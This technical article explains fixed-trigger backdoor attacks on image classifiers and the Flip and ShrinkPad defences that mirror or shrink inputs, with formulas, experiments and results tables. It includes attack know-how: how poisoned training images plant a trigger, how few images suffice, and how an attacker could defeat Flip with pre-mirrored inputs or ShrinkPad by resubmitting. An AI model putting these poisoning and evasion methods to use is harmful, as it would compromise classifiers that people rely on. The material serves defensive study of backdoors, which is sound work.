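# Flipping and shrinking inputs to defeat fixed-trigger backdoors in image classifiers

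## Backdoors with a fixed trigger and the defender's options

A backdoor in an image classifier is a hidden rule, learned in training, that makes the model output a label chosen by an attacker (the target label) whenever a certain pattern (the trigger) appears in the picture. On pictures without the trigger, the model performs about as well as a model without a backdoor, so its owner has little reason to suspect anything. Many attacks in the research literature use a fixed trigger, which looks the same and appears in the same place in the training pictures and in the pictures the attacker later submits. These backdoors often fail when the trigger moves by a few pixels. A defender can exploit this without knowing the trigger, by mirroring or slightly shrinking every picture before it reaches the model.

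The classifiers are neural networks, functions with a very large number of adjustable weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs on a large set of labelled pictures agree with the labels. This takes a great deal of computing, so many users pay a cloud provider to do it or download a network someone else has trained. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that a dishonest supplier could plant a backdoor in such a network. In the paper's scenario, the user specifies the network's design, the supplier returns the weights, and the user accepts them if the network is accurate enough on some privately held pictures. That check cannot expose a backdoor, because the private pictures do not contain the trigger. When Gu and colleagues planted backdoors in a network that reads handwritten digits, its error rate on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points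 and sometimes fell.

### How poisoning plants a backdoor

The usual method is to tamper with the training pictures. The attacker takes some of them, adds the trigger, changes their labels to the target label and mixes them in with the rest. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, the work that proposed flipping and shrinking as defences, write the stamping step as one formula:

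x' = (1 − a)x + a·t

Here x is the original image, t is the trigger, x' is the poisoned image, and a is the trigger's opacity at each pixel, between 0 and 1. The multiplication is done pixel by pixel. A pixel is unchanged where a is 0, replaced by the trigger where a is 1, and a mixture of original and trigger for values in between.

CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, has 50,000 training pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as deer, ship and truck. Suppose the trigger is a white patch of 3 by 3 pixels in the bottom right corner of such a picture. The opacity a is then 1 for the nine pixels in the patch and 0 for the other 1,015, so the patch covers less than 1% of the picture. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, a pixel of brightness 100 in the patch becomes 255. If a is 0.2 instead, the same pixel becomes 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 255 = 131, so the patch is paler and the picture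 still shows through it.

Training then runs as it would on clean data, minimising the average error over the poisoned and untouched pictures together. A ship, a cat and a truck that all carry the patch and the label "deer" have little else in common, so the easiest way for the network to fit them is to associate the patch with "deer". Because the network also trains on the untouched pictures, it still behaves normally on images without the patch. Planting a backdoor can take very few poisoned images. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019) repeated the method of Gu and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and planted a working backdoor with about 75, or 0.15% of the training set.

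Whether the trigger stays in a fixed position depends on whether the attacker stamps it before or after data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping that most training pipelines apply to images. If the attacker stamps it before, the trigger shifts with the image. Li and colleagues stamp it after cropping, so it lands on the same pixels every time. An attacker who runs the training can arrange this, but one who only adds images to somebody else's dataset cannot.

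### Measuring the damage

Clean accuracy is the share of images without a trigger that the model classifies correctly. With a defence in place, one measures it with the defence switched on, and any fall is part of the defence's price. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images from other classes that the model assigns to the target label:

ASR = Pr[ C(S(x)) = target | y ≠ target ]

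where C is the classifier, S is the stamping step and y is the true class of the picture x.

The condition after the bar excludes pictures that already belong to the target class, since a model that labels a triggered deer "deer" is correct. Li and colleagues and Tsipras and colleagues both apply this condition, but the formula in a recent survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), omits it. On a test set with ten equal classes, the same harmless model can have an ASR of about 10% by the survey's formula and near zero by the stricter one. Small differences in ASR between papers therefore mean little until one has checked how each paper calculated it.

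### Three attacks

The BadNets attack, named after the paper by Gu and colleagues, uses an opaque patch as its trigger. For handwritten digits, they used a single bright pixel or a small bright pattern in the bottom right corner, after checking that this spot was always dark in ordinary digits. For road signs, they used stickers about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, and each made the network misclassify more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. When they photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it on it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

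An opaque patch is easy to spot if anyone looks at the training pictures. The Blended attack of Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, instead lays a whole second picture faintly over the first, using a low value of a at every pixel. Chen and colleagues tried a Hello Kitty cartoon and a sheet of random noise against a face recognition network whose data held around 600,000 photographs of 1,283 people. Their attacker knows neither the network nor the training set and can only add a few pictures. With 115 poisoned images carrying the noise at an opacity of 0.2, the attack succeeded 54% of the time when the trigger had the same opacity in use, and 97% of the time when its opacity was raised to 0.5. An attacker can keep the trigger faint in training, where people may inspect it, and make it bolder in use. The trigger stays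 in the same place, but it is not strictly "fixed" because its opacity changes.

Both attacks leave mislabelled pictures behind. Tsipras and colleagues showed that these are easy to find. They poisoned 100 of 50,000 pictures, used a small trusted classifier to rank the whole set by how badly each label fitted, and found about 20 of the poisoned pictures among the 300 worst. Their label-consistent attack avoids this by poisoning only pictures that already belong to the target class, so every label is correct.

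Stamping a patch on such pictures is not enough by itself, because the network can recognise a deer without using the patch. Even with a quarter of the target class stamped, the ASR exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. Tsipras and colleagues therefore made the pictures harder for a network to recognise before stamping them. They tried using an image generator to morph each picture part of the way towards another class, but adding small pixel changes calculated to mislead a separately trained network worked better. A person still sees a deer, but the patch is easier for the network being trained to learn. In its final form, the attack succeeded with 300 poisoned images, 0.6% of the training set.

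In that final form, Tsipras and colleagues put a faint copy of the trigger in all four corners of the image, mirrored so that a left-to-right flip leaves the pattern unchanged. They did this because ordinary data augmentation during training had made a patch in one corner essentially useless for this attack. The same symmetry also protects the trigger from a defender who flips images after training.

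The same attack name can refer to different triggers. Li and colleagues test "Blended" with the 3 by 3 patch from their BadNets test, at an opacity of 0.2. Later papers generally blend a whole picture over the image, as Chen and colleagues did. A defence that works by moving a small patch off its corner may do much less against a pattern that fills the frame, so a good result against the first kind of Blended does not show that the defence works against the second.

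| Attack | Trigger in the original work | Trigger in the defence tests of Li and colleagues | Images they poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Opaque pixel, pattern or sticker | Opaque 3 × 3 patch | 25% of the training set, relabelled |
| Blended | Whole picture or noise at low opacity | The same 3 × 3 patch at opacity 0.2 | 20% of the training set, relabelled |
| Label-consistent | Faint pattern in all four corners | Symmetrical pattern at opacity 0.25 | 25% of the target class, labels kept |

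The shares in the last column are far above the 0.15% that can be enough for BadNets. With no defence, the ASR in these tests was between 95.6% and 100%, so any later drop is not due to a weak attack.

### Location and appearance

To define when a trigger moves or changes, Li and colleagues use the minimum covering box, the smallest rectangle that contains every pixel where a is not zero. The trigger's location is the position of the box's bottom right pixel. Its appearance is the colours and arrangement of the non-zero pixels in the box.

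For the white corner patch, the box is the patch and the location is column 32, row 32. Sliding the patch two columns to the left changes the location to column 30 and leaves the appearance unchanged. Dimming the white to grey changes only the appearance. Mirroring the whole picture moves the patch to the bottom left, where its location is column 3, and reverses any pattern inside it.

The definitions suit a compact patch best. A trigger with a copy in each corner, or one that covers the whole picture, has a box as large as the image. Its location is then always the bottom right pixel of the image, so only appearance distinguishes one such trigger from another.

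A fixed trigger (papers often call it "static") has the same location and appearance in training and in use. Trigger alignment is how closely the trigger in an input matches the position, size and pixel values of the one the model learned. In experiments by Li and colleagues, shifting the trigger by two or three pixels cut the attack success rate (ASR) of BadNets from 100% to below 50%, and a defender can exploit this sensitivity.

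### The defender's position

Defenders usually know very little. Li and colleagues describe one user who buys a finished model, receiving its design and weights but no account of the training, and another who sends data to an outside platform and gets a model back. A customer of an online classification service (an API) can only submit pictures and receive labels, with no access to the training data or weights. None of these defenders knows what the trigger looks like, which label it produces, or whether there is a backdoor at all. Abbasi and colleagues add practical limits, including a shortage of trusted clean pictures, a finite computing budget, and the chance that attackers will adapt to any defence that becomes common.

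Li and colleagues point out that a backdoor attacker can shape the model's weights but does not control how the finished model handles an input. The attacker can submit a triggered image, but the defender decides what happens to it before it reaches the model.

This leaves the defender three options, the first of which is to change the input. The Flip defence mirrors every picture left to right before classification. ShrinkPad-s instead shrinks the picture's height and width by s pixels each, then restores its original size with randomly placed black padding. Both defences require only the picture, so even the API customer can use them, though a model may classify altered pictures a little less accurately.

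A defender can also reject the input. The model classifies the original picture and some altered copies, and the defender rejects the picture if the answers form a suspicious pattern. This also works from outside the model, but it requires extra model runs, and a false alarm means rejecting a clean picture.

The third option is to change the model, for example by removing the parts that respond to the trigger or, if the defender has the training data, by retraining without the suspect pictures. This takes more computing than the other two options and requires access to the weights or the training process, and often some clean data, so an API customer can't do it. But it is the only option that can remove the backdoor. Changing or rejecting inputs leaves the backdoor in place, so the defender has to keep doing it for every picture.

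### Where the idea came from

Li and colleagues posted the first version of their preprint on 9 April 2020 and revised it in January 2021. In the first version, they already reported that small changes to the trigger can disable a backdoor and proposed that defenders exploit this by transforming their inputs. In April 2021, they presented the same weakness from the attacker's side in a workshop paper on attacks in the physical world. They argued that fixed-trigger attacks are far less effective there because someone holding a printed trigger up to a camera cannot control exactly where it appears in the frame or what colours the camera records.

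The Post-it on the stop sign is not a counterexample, because the trigger had already varied during training. Gu and colleagues scaled the sticker to each sign in their training pictures, and the signs appeared at many sizes and angles. The trigger also varied in training when Chen and colleagues got a backdoor to respond to real glasses on real faces. They found that they had to poison the training set with camera photographs, taken from several angles, as well as digitally edited ones.

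## Why a moved or altered trigger stops working

Li and colleagues measured this weakness by moving the trigger in one experiment and changing its brightness in another. Both experiments used the BadNets attack on two common convolutional networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-34, trained on CIFAR-10. The trigger was a 3 by 3 patch of black pixels (value 0) and mid-grey pixels (value 128) in the bottom right corner of a quarter of the training images. Because so many images were poisoned, a backdoor that the network had only partly learned can't explain the results.

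In the location experiment, they stamped the same patch at other positions on the test pictures and plotted the ASR at each as a heatmap. The ASR was 100% at the position used in training, but below 50% when the patch was two or three pixels away, less than a tenth of the picture's width. The patch is three pixels wide, so moving it two pixels sideways leaves one column overlapping its old position, and moving it three leaves no overlap.

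*Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019), a paper on finding visible triggers in trained models, had earlier reported a similar result. Its experiment put a small butterfly in the bottom left corner of every poisoned training image, then tested the model on four groups of 1,000 triggered images. The model reliably gave the target label only when the butterfly was in that corner.

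In the brightness experiment, Li and colleagues kept the patch in its corner and changed its grey pixels to other values between 0 and 255. Darkening the pixels cut the ASR sharply, but brightening them made no difference. The workshop version, *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021), reports only that brightening made no "significant" difference.

This asymmetry suggests that the network responds only when the contrast between the grey and black pixels is high enough. A filter in a convolutional network multiplies pixel values by weights and adds up the products. Suppose one filter has a weight of +1 on each grey pixel of the patch and −1 on each black one. Each grey pixel then adds 128 to the filter's output. Raising the grey pixels to 255 almost doubles the output, and lowering them to 64 halves it. If the later layers produce the target label only when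 the output is at least about 100 per grey pixel, the brighter patch still works and the darker one doesn't. At 0 the patch is all black, and the filter's output is zero.

Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, who devised the label-consistent attack, found a result that fits this interpretation. They trained models on a very faint trigger, then tested them with both that trigger and a full-strength version. Whenever the faint trigger worked more than 20% of the time, the full-strength one raised the ASR to nearly 100%.

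Li and colleagues don't explain why a moved or altered trigger stops working. They say the exact relationship between a trigger's appearance and the attack's success is hard to describe because appearance can change in so many ways. They varied only the trigger's grey level, not the shape or arrangement of its pixels, so their evidence on appearance is weaker than their evidence on location. Some changes in appearance don't weaken the attack, and noise and colour shifts, which leave the trigger in place, are poor defences.

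### Why position matters to a convolutional network

The location result is surprising, because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the picture. For a single row of pixels x and a filter f with 2k + 1 weights, the output at position t is

y[t] = Σ f[j] · x[t − j], summed over j from −k to k.

In practice, a filter that detects the patch in one corner may not detect it elsewhere, because pictures have edges and most networks discard some of the filter's responses along the way. Without these two effects, the patch's position should not matter. If a pattern moved three pixels to the left, the filter's response would move three pixels to the left as well. Many networks, including ResNets, then average each filter's responses over the whole picture, a step called global pooling, which would discard the position.

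Near an edge, a filter extends past the picture, so the picture is usually surrounded with zeros (zero-padding). Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed how this lets a network detect where something is. For example, a filter with three weights can output, at each position, the brightness of the pixel to the right. A bright pixel in column 5 then produces a response in column 4, but a bright pixel in column 1 produces none because there is no column 0. After global pooling, the output is zero for a bright pixel in the first column and positive for one in any other column. The network can therefore distinguish the left edge from the rest of the picture, even though it uses the same weights everywhere.

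With one small filter, the effect reaches only a pixel or so from the edge. But networks stack many layers, so a single response deep in the network can depend on a region larger than the whole picture. To see how far the effect extends, Kayhan and van Gemert placed a small photograph in the top left or bottom right of a black square and trained networks to identify its position. They then added increasingly wide black borders. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-34, could still identify the position with a border of 128 pixels. In a CIFAR-10 picture, no pixel is more than 16 pixels from an edge, and a trigger in the corner touches two edges.

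Another experiment by Kayhan and van Gemert tested whether a network that can use position will do so, on a scale close to that of a backdoor trigger. They put a red and a green block, each 4 by 4 pixels, on a black picture of 32 by 32. The correct label depended only on which block was on the left. In the training pictures, however, one class always appeared near the top and the other near the bottom, so a network could also get every answer right from the height alone. A network with ordinary zero-padding scored 99.8% on new pictures with the same arrangement, but 8.4% on pictures with the heights swapped, far below the 50% expected from guessing. It had mostly learned the blocks' height and ignored the order of the colours.

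Networks also encode position when their task does not obviously require it. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, froze the weights of networks trained for object recognition and trained a small add-on to predict each pixel's horizontal position from the networks' internal signals. The correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.74 for VGG-16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152, compared with 0.01 when the add-on was given only the picture. In VGG-16, signals from the deepest layers predicted position much better than those from the earliest (0.66 against 0.10).

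Researchers disagree about the role of padding. When Islam and colleagues removed it from VGG-16, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.38, though some of that fall may be due to running the network in a way its weights did not suit. In a follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), Islam, Kowal and colleagues concluded that a network without padding cannot encode position. Kayhan and van Gemert's results with the coloured blocks suggest otherwise. Their network without padding scored 100% on the original arrangement and 0.2% on the swapped one, so it relied entirely on position. They attribute this to edge pixels meeting even fewer of the filter's weights when there is no padding. Adding enough padding for every weight to pass over every pixel removed the effect, and the network then scored 89.7% on both arrangements.

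Global pooling does not erase information about position either. In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) placed each CIFAR-10 picture in one cell of a black grid and trained a network based on ResNet-18 to identify the cell. Its accuracy was 100%, even on a 7 by 7 grid, although its last step was a global average. Pooling averages each channel (the output of one filter) separately, so the pattern of active channels can still encode position. For example, one channel might respond mainly to things on the left and another to things on the right. When the researchers shuffled the channels at random, accuracy at identifying the cell fell to 21.4%, while accuracy at recognising the object fell only from 82.1% to 69.9%.

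Downsampling is the other reason position matters. To save computation, most networks keep only every second response at several layers. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, give the example of a filter that responds only when a pattern is exactly centred under it. The network keeps the response if the pattern is centred on an even pixel, but discards it if the pattern moves by one pixel to an odd position. In one large network they studied, the total downsampling factor is 60 in each direction, so only one shift in 3,600 is certain to leave the output unchanged.

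In some tests, moving an ordinary photograph by a single pixel changed the network's answer almost 30% of the time. A network trained on CIFAR-10 without downsampling gave the same answers wherever the object was, with a similar accuracy of about 80%, but this takes too much computing for larger pictures. Blurring the responses before discarding some of them only partly helps. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) also attributes the sensitivity to both downsampling and edge effects.

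A filter that responds more broadly, without needing the pattern to be exactly centred, would still work after downsampling. Whether a network learns such filters depends largely on its training pictures. *Tracking translation invariance in CNNs* (2021) cites earlier work in which augmented training data mattered more for tolerance to shifts than filter size or the number of pooling layers. Azulay and Weiss add that this tolerance is narrow, since their networks were stable only on pictures that resembled the training set, even though they had trained on randomly cropped pictures. Nothing in the training objective rewards a network for tolerating shifts of patterns that never shifted in training.

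### How much of this applies to backdoors

This plausibly explains the heatmap. In Li and colleagues' training set, ships and trucks appeared at slightly different positions, so the network had to recognise them in all of those positions. The patch was always on the same nine pixels. Its pattern and position predicted the target label equally well, so the network could rely on both, as it could with the coloured blocks.

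Training may also reward the network for relying on the trigger's position. Small arrangements of black and grey pixels occur naturally in clean pictures, which the network must also label correctly. A detector that responded to such an arrangement anywhere would raise more false alarms during training than one tied to the corner. None of these experiments tests this conjecture.

The link between the general findings and backdoors is an inference, because Li and colleagues did not vary the padding or downsampling of their networks, and the experiments on position encoding contain no backdoors. The closest connection comes from *SoK* (2023), a systematic comparison of trigger designs. It found that the ASR can depend on where the attacker places the trigger and interpreted this as a sign that networks sometimes use absolute location. However, no position was best in every setting, and comparing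 trigger positions is not the same as moving a trigger after training. A more direct test would plant the same patch in a network without downsampling, or in one with the extra padding of Kayhan and van Gemert, and redraw the heatmap. If the backdoor then worked everywhere, the network's design would be the cause of the original failures. If it still failed after a small move, the training pictures would be the more likely cause.

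### When the trigger moves during training

Li and colleagues stamped the patch after augmentation, so it never moved in training. Their augmentation added four pixels of padding to each side of a clean picture and cut out a random 32 by 32 crop, shifting the content by up to four pixels in any direction.

If an attacker adds stamped images to someone else's dataset, the same cropping happens after the stamping. Nine horizontal and nine vertical offsets give 81 possible crops. The corner patch survives whole in 25 of them, loses one or more rows or columns in 24, and disappears in 32. Where it survives whole, it lies zero to four pixels in from each edge. If the pipeline also mirrors images at random, half the time the patch will be on the left side.

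This should make the backdoor harder to plant, because many poisoned images would reach the network with a damaged trigger or none. But a backdoor that the network did learn should still work when the trigger moves slightly, because the network would have learned it at many positions.

Some evidence suggests that augmentation during training makes a backdoor harder to plant. Random flips and small crops, applied after stamping, defeated the single-corner trigger of Turner and colleagues. When the trigger was copied into every corner, the same augmentation raised the attack success rate. They suggest that augmented images are harder to classify, which makes the network rely more on the trigger. Some part of the four-corner trigger stays visible in every crop, so the single patch probably failed more because it was often missing or on the wrong side than because it moved by a pixel or two.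 These attacks were label-consistent, though, so the network could always use the real features of the target class. BadNets uses wrong labels, which should make the network more likely to learn whatever remains of the patch, so augmentation may weaken that attack less.

Stronger augmentation can lower the ASR further. CutMix, for example, pastes a rectangle from one training picture onto another and mixes their labels in proportion to the areas. In *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020), it cut the ASR of a 4 by 4 patch on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 36%. In a similar test for *DP-InstaHide* (2021), with every picture in the target class poisoned, it cut the ASR from 98.3% to 14.1%. CutMix can cover the patch or carry it into a picture with a different label, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of shifts alone. Mixup,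 which blends two whole pictures and so leaves the patch in place, did not stop the attack in the 2020 experiment.

The evidence that such a backdoor would tolerate movement is less direct. Li and colleagues made their heatmap only for a trigger that stayed in one place during training. They did find that a backdoor survives flipping and shrinking if the attacker applies those changes to the poisoned images, but this is a stronger treatment than a victim's routine cropping.

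The figure of two or three pixels therefore applies only to an attacker who controls the training, stamps the trigger last and does not expect anyone to move it. This attacker's backdoor is the most fragile by default, but they are also best placed to fix it. Someone who can only contribute images has to accept the victim's augmentation, so their backdoor may be weaker but less sensitive to the trigger's position.

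### Inside the network

A fall in the ASR could mean that the network no longer detects the trigger, or that it still detects it but gives more weight to the features of the ship. To look inside the network, Li and colleagues compared clean images, triggered images, and triggered images shrunk by four pixels and padded (ShrinkPad-4).

They first used saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the network's score for a class. A pixel's value is the size of the derivative of the score with respect to that pixel.

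They also traced critical data routing paths, which show which channels in each layer matter for a given picture. The method attaches an adjustable gate λ, zero or greater, to every channel and multiplies the channel's output by it. It then looks for the gates that minimise

L(f(x), f(x; λ)) + γ Σ |λ|

where f(x) is the network's normal output, f(x; λ) is its output with the gates in place, and L measures the difference between them. The second term penalises open gates, with γ setting the strength of the penalty. Channels that the network does not need for its answer are therefore closed off, and those that remain form the path. Li and colleagues did this for 100 clean test pictures from outside the target class, together with the triggered and the transformed version of each, and calculated how closely the paths matched in every layer.

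Results from both methods suggest that the network does not detect the transformed trigger. The ordinary BadNets model processed transformed triggered images much as it processed clean ones. ShrinkPad changes both the trigger's location and its appearance, so the comparison cannot show which change was responsible. In contrast, a model trained on moving triggers still processed the transformed images as triggered ones.

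## How flipping and shrinking work, step by step

Flip and ShrinkPad both add one step before classification. Without a defence, the system outputs C(x), the model's label for the picture x. With one, it outputs C(T(x)), where T is the transformation. Li and colleagues measure how well an attack survives by calculating the ASR on transformed pictures:

R = Pr[ C(T(S(x))) = target | y ≠ target ]

The attacker stamps the trigger (S), then the defender transforms the whole picture (T), trigger included.

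### Flip

Flip reverses the order of the pixels in every row. In a picture W pixels wide, with columns numbered from 1, the pixel in column j moves to column W + 1 − j. A CIFAR-10 picture is 32 pixels wide, so the new column is 33 − j. A patch in the bottom right corner, in columns 30, 31 and 32, moves to columns 3, 2 and 1 at the bottom left, 29 columns from where the model learned it. Flip has no settings or randomness, and it doesn't change any pixel's value.

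In tests Li and colleagues published in 2020 and 2021, Flip cut the ASR of BadNets from 100% to 1.1% on VGG-19 and 0.8% on ResNet-34. For their small-patch version of Blended, the ASR fell from 100% to 0.9% and 0.8% on the same networks, respectively. Clean accuracy fell by 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points, depending on the attack and the network.

An ASR of about 1% is probably the lowest possible, because a model with no backdoor would also mistake a few ships and cats for deer, the target label in these tests. With Flip on, the VGG-19 model with the BadNets backdoor misclassified 9% of clean pictures. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, about 1% of the pictures from other classes would be labelled "deer" even without the trigger.

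A low ASR doesn't guarantee the right answer, because a triggered ship that the model labels "truck" still counts as a failed attack. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, a paper on correcting a backdoored model's internal signals as it runs, therefore measure how many triggered pictures receive their true label. They point out that a self-driving car can't ignore a traffic sign just because someone has put a sticker on it. Li and colleagues report clean accuracy and ASR, but not how many triggered pictures receive their true label. They did find that shrunk triggered pictures follow much the same paths through the network as clean ones, which suggests that the model usually gives the true label, at least with ShrinkPad.

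### When Flip fails

Flip did not lower the ASR of the label-consistent attack, which went from 95.6% to 95.7% on VGG-19 and from 98.7% to 98.8% on ResNet-34. Li and colleagues attribute this to the symmetry of the four-corner trigger. Flip swaps the left and right copies of the trigger, so every trigger pixel lands on a pixel of equal value, and the model still receives the trigger it learned even though the rest of the image is mirrored.

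The correct labels that give the label-consistent attack its name play no part in its failure. *REFINE* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a newer defence, reimplemented the attack with the same corner patch it used for BadNets. Flip would move that patch to the other side of the image in either attack.

Flip can also fail on a trigger near the vertical midline, because a patch whose centre is d pixels from the midline moves by only 2d pixels. For example, a patch in columns 15 to 17 moves one pixel, to columns 16 to 18. If its pattern is also symmetric, the backdoor will probably still work, because in the location experiment the ASR fell below 50% only after a shift of two or three pixels.

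An attacker who knows that Flip is on can defeat it without changing the model. Mirroring a picture twice restores it, so the attacker can submit the mirror image of an ordinary triggered picture, with the patch reversed and in the bottom left corner. Flip then returns the patch to its original orientation in the bottom right corner. A defender could respond by flipping at random, but then an ordinary triggered picture would activate the backdoor whenever the defender didn't flip it.

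Flip also relies on objects looking much the same in a mirror. The CIFAR-10 classes are animals and vehicles, for which left and right rarely matter. Text, many handwritten digits and the numbers on speed-limit signs look different when mirrored, and a model trained only on normal ones has not learned the mirrored versions. A mirrored "turn left" sign is worse because it looks like a normal "turn right" sign. A defender can fix this by swapping the two labels back after classification, but text has no such fix. The accuracy loss of less than one point is therefore weak evidence of how well Flip would work on a road-sign or document classifier.

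### The ShrinkPad algorithm

ShrinkPad moves the picture without mirroring it, so text and arrows still read correctly. For a picture W pixels wide and W pixels high, ShrinkPad-s works as follows:

1. Shrink the picture to W − s pixels on each side by bilinear interpolation. Each new pixel is a weighted average of the four old pixels nearest to the matching point in the original, and nearer pixels count for more.
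2. Choose two whole numbers at random, dx and dy, each between 0 and s.
3. Place the shrunk picture on a black square of W by W pixels, dx columns from the left edge and dy rows from the top.
4. Classify the result.

With s = 4, a CIFAR-10 picture shrinks to 28 by 28 pixels. Adding four black columns and four black rows then restores its original size. The columns are split at random between left and right, and the rows between top and bottom. The horizontal and vertical offsets each have five possible values, so there are 5 × 5 = 25 possible placements, or (s + 1)² in general.

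Earlier work used the same procedure against adversarial examples, pictures with small changes calculated to mislead an already trained network. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) counts four placements when a picture of 330 pixels per side is padded to 331, matching the formula for s = 1. Even with so few placements, adversarial examples made by repeated small adjustments often failed when the placement changed. Backdoors were much less sensitive to a one-pixel shift.

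Li and colleagues describe the padding as random but don't state the probability of each offset. The calculations below assume that all offsets are equally likely. *BackdoorBox* (2023), a toolbox of backdoor attacks and defences that includes ShrinkPad, gives an example with a picture size of 32 and a padding of 4. The example fits the geometry but doesn't show how the code chooses the offsets.

The toolbox's instructions are also inconsistent about the size setting. The paper tells users to choose it to suit their own pictures, but *BackdoorBox*, published on GitHub by THUYimingLi, labels it as the size to shrink to. If that label is right, a setting of 32 would not shrink 32-pixel pictures at all, so users should check the picture size at each step.

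### Where the corner patch lands

The patch fills columns 30 to 32, so it runs from 29 to 32 pixels from the left edge of the picture. Shrinking the picture to 28 pixels multiplies every distance by 28/32 = 0.875, so the patch then runs from 25.375 to 28 and is about 2.6 pixels wide. The offset dx moves it to the right, and its outer edge reaches 32 again only if dx = 4. The same is true vertically, so the outer corner returns to its old place in one of the 25 placements, or 4%.

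In another three placements, the corner is at most one pixel off in each direction. In the remaining 21 (84%), it is at least two pixels off in at least one direction.

Shrinking also changes the patch that returns to its corner. Its innermost column becomes 64% patch and 36% background, and the rest of the pattern blurs too. Li and colleagues used a patch of black (0) and white (255) pixels in these tests. If the middle pixel is white and the pixels around it are black, the middle pixel keeps only 62% of its value and falls from 255 to about 157. Darkening the trigger's lighter pixels weakened the backdoor in the earlier brightness experiment.

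With s = 1, the patch shrinks only to 2.9 pixels wide, and there are four possible placements. One puts the corner back in its original position, and the other three leave it one pixel off in one or both directions. With s = 2, the patch shrinks to 2.8 pixels wide, and there are nine possible placements. Four leave the corner within one pixel of its original position, including one that puts it back exactly. The table compares these shares with the measured ASR of BadNets.

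| s | Width of the shrunk patch | Placements | Corner returns exactly | Corner within one pixel | Measured ASR, VGG-19 | Measured ASR, ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 pixels | 4 | 25% | 100% | 91.8% | 58.1% |
| 2 | 2.8 pixels | 9 | 11% | 44% | 22.7% | 14.9% |
| 3 | 2.7 pixels | 16 | 6% | 25% | 2.6% | 6.5% |
| 4 | 2.6 pixels | 25 | 4% | 16% | 1.6% | 1.5% |

A shift of one pixel is not enough to disable the backdoor reliably, and how much it helps depends on the network. If the backdoor needed an exact match, the ASR for s = 1 would be about 25%, but it was far higher. On VGG-19, it was 91.8%. The exact placement could contribute at most 25 percentage points of that, so the attack must have succeeded at least 89% of the time in the other three placements. The same calculation gives at least 44% for ResNet-34.

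For s = 2, the measured values lie between the two predictions, as expected if a one-pixel error sometimes matters. For s = 4, they are lower than the share of exact returns, and ordinary misclassifications account for most of the remaining ASR. VGG-19 misclassified 12.4% of clean pictures with ShrinkPad-4 on, which would put about 1.4% of pictures from other classes under "deer" even without a trigger. The measured ASR was 1.6%, so the backdoor seems to have failed even when the patch was back in its corner.

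The blurring is a likely reason. Another possibility is that the code never draws the largest offset, an easy mistake because many random-number functions exclude the upper limit. In that case the patch would never have returned to its corner, and the results for s = 1 would have come entirely from patches one pixel off both horizontally and vertically.

Because the transformations are random, an attacker can resubmit a triggered picture and may succeed on a later try. If each submission independently has a 22.7% chance of success, as the average for ShrinkPad-2 on VGG-19 would suggest, five submissions have a 72% chance of at least one success. Resubmitting helps much less against ShrinkPad-4, where the trigger itself contributes almost nothing to the ASR.

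### Triggers in other positions

The corner is the best place for a trigger from the defender's point of view. A point at distance x from the left edge ends up at x(1 − s/W) + dx, so it moves by

dx − s·x/W

pixels. With s = 4, a point at the right edge moves between zero and four pixels to the left. A point in the middle of the picture moves at most two pixels in either direction, because the shrinking and the average offset cancel out. A trigger in the centre therefore stays within about one pixel of its old position in nine of the 25 placements, compared with four for a trigger in the corner. THUYimingLi accordingly describe ShrinkPad as a defence against triggers in corners. Since Li and colleagues put their BadNets and Blended patches in the corner, their results probably overstate how well a padding of 4 works against a small patch elsewhere.

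ShrinkPad works against the label-consistent attack, although Flip fails. Shrinking pulls the four corners of the picture closer together, so no offset can return all four copies of the trigger to their original positions at once. But each copy returns to its position under a different offset. With s = 2, one copy is exactly where it was in training in four of the nine possible placements, compared with one of nine for a single patch. This may be why the attack withstood more shrinking than BadNets. On VGG-19, its ASR was 67.1% with s = 2, 19.8% with s = 3 and 3.7% with s = 4, while that of BadNets was 22.7% with s = 2 and 2.6% with s = 3.

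The first version of the preprint, from April 2020, has the full results for all four shrinking sizes. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then ASR, in per cent.

| Attack and network | No defence | Flip | ShrinkPad-1 | ShrinkPad-2 | ShrinkPad-3 | ShrinkPad-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, VGG-19 | 91.9 / 100 | 91.0 / 1.1 | 88.1 / 91.8 | 88.7 / 22.7 | 88.7 / 2.6 | 87.6 / 1.6 |
| Blended, VGG-19 | 91.5 / 100 | 91.1 / 0.9 | 88.0 / 94.8 | 88.6 / 40.8 | 88.2 / 10.1 | 88.3 / 1.8 |
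| Label-consistent, VGG-19 | 91.3 / 95.6 | 90.5 / 95.7 | 88.0 / 93.2 | 88.1 / 67.1 | 88.2 / 19.8 | 87.5 / 3.7 |
| BadNets, ResNet-34 | 94.1 / 100 | 93.6 / 0.8 | 90.9 / 58.1 | 92.1 / 14.9 | 90.7 / 6.5 | 91.4 / 1.5 |
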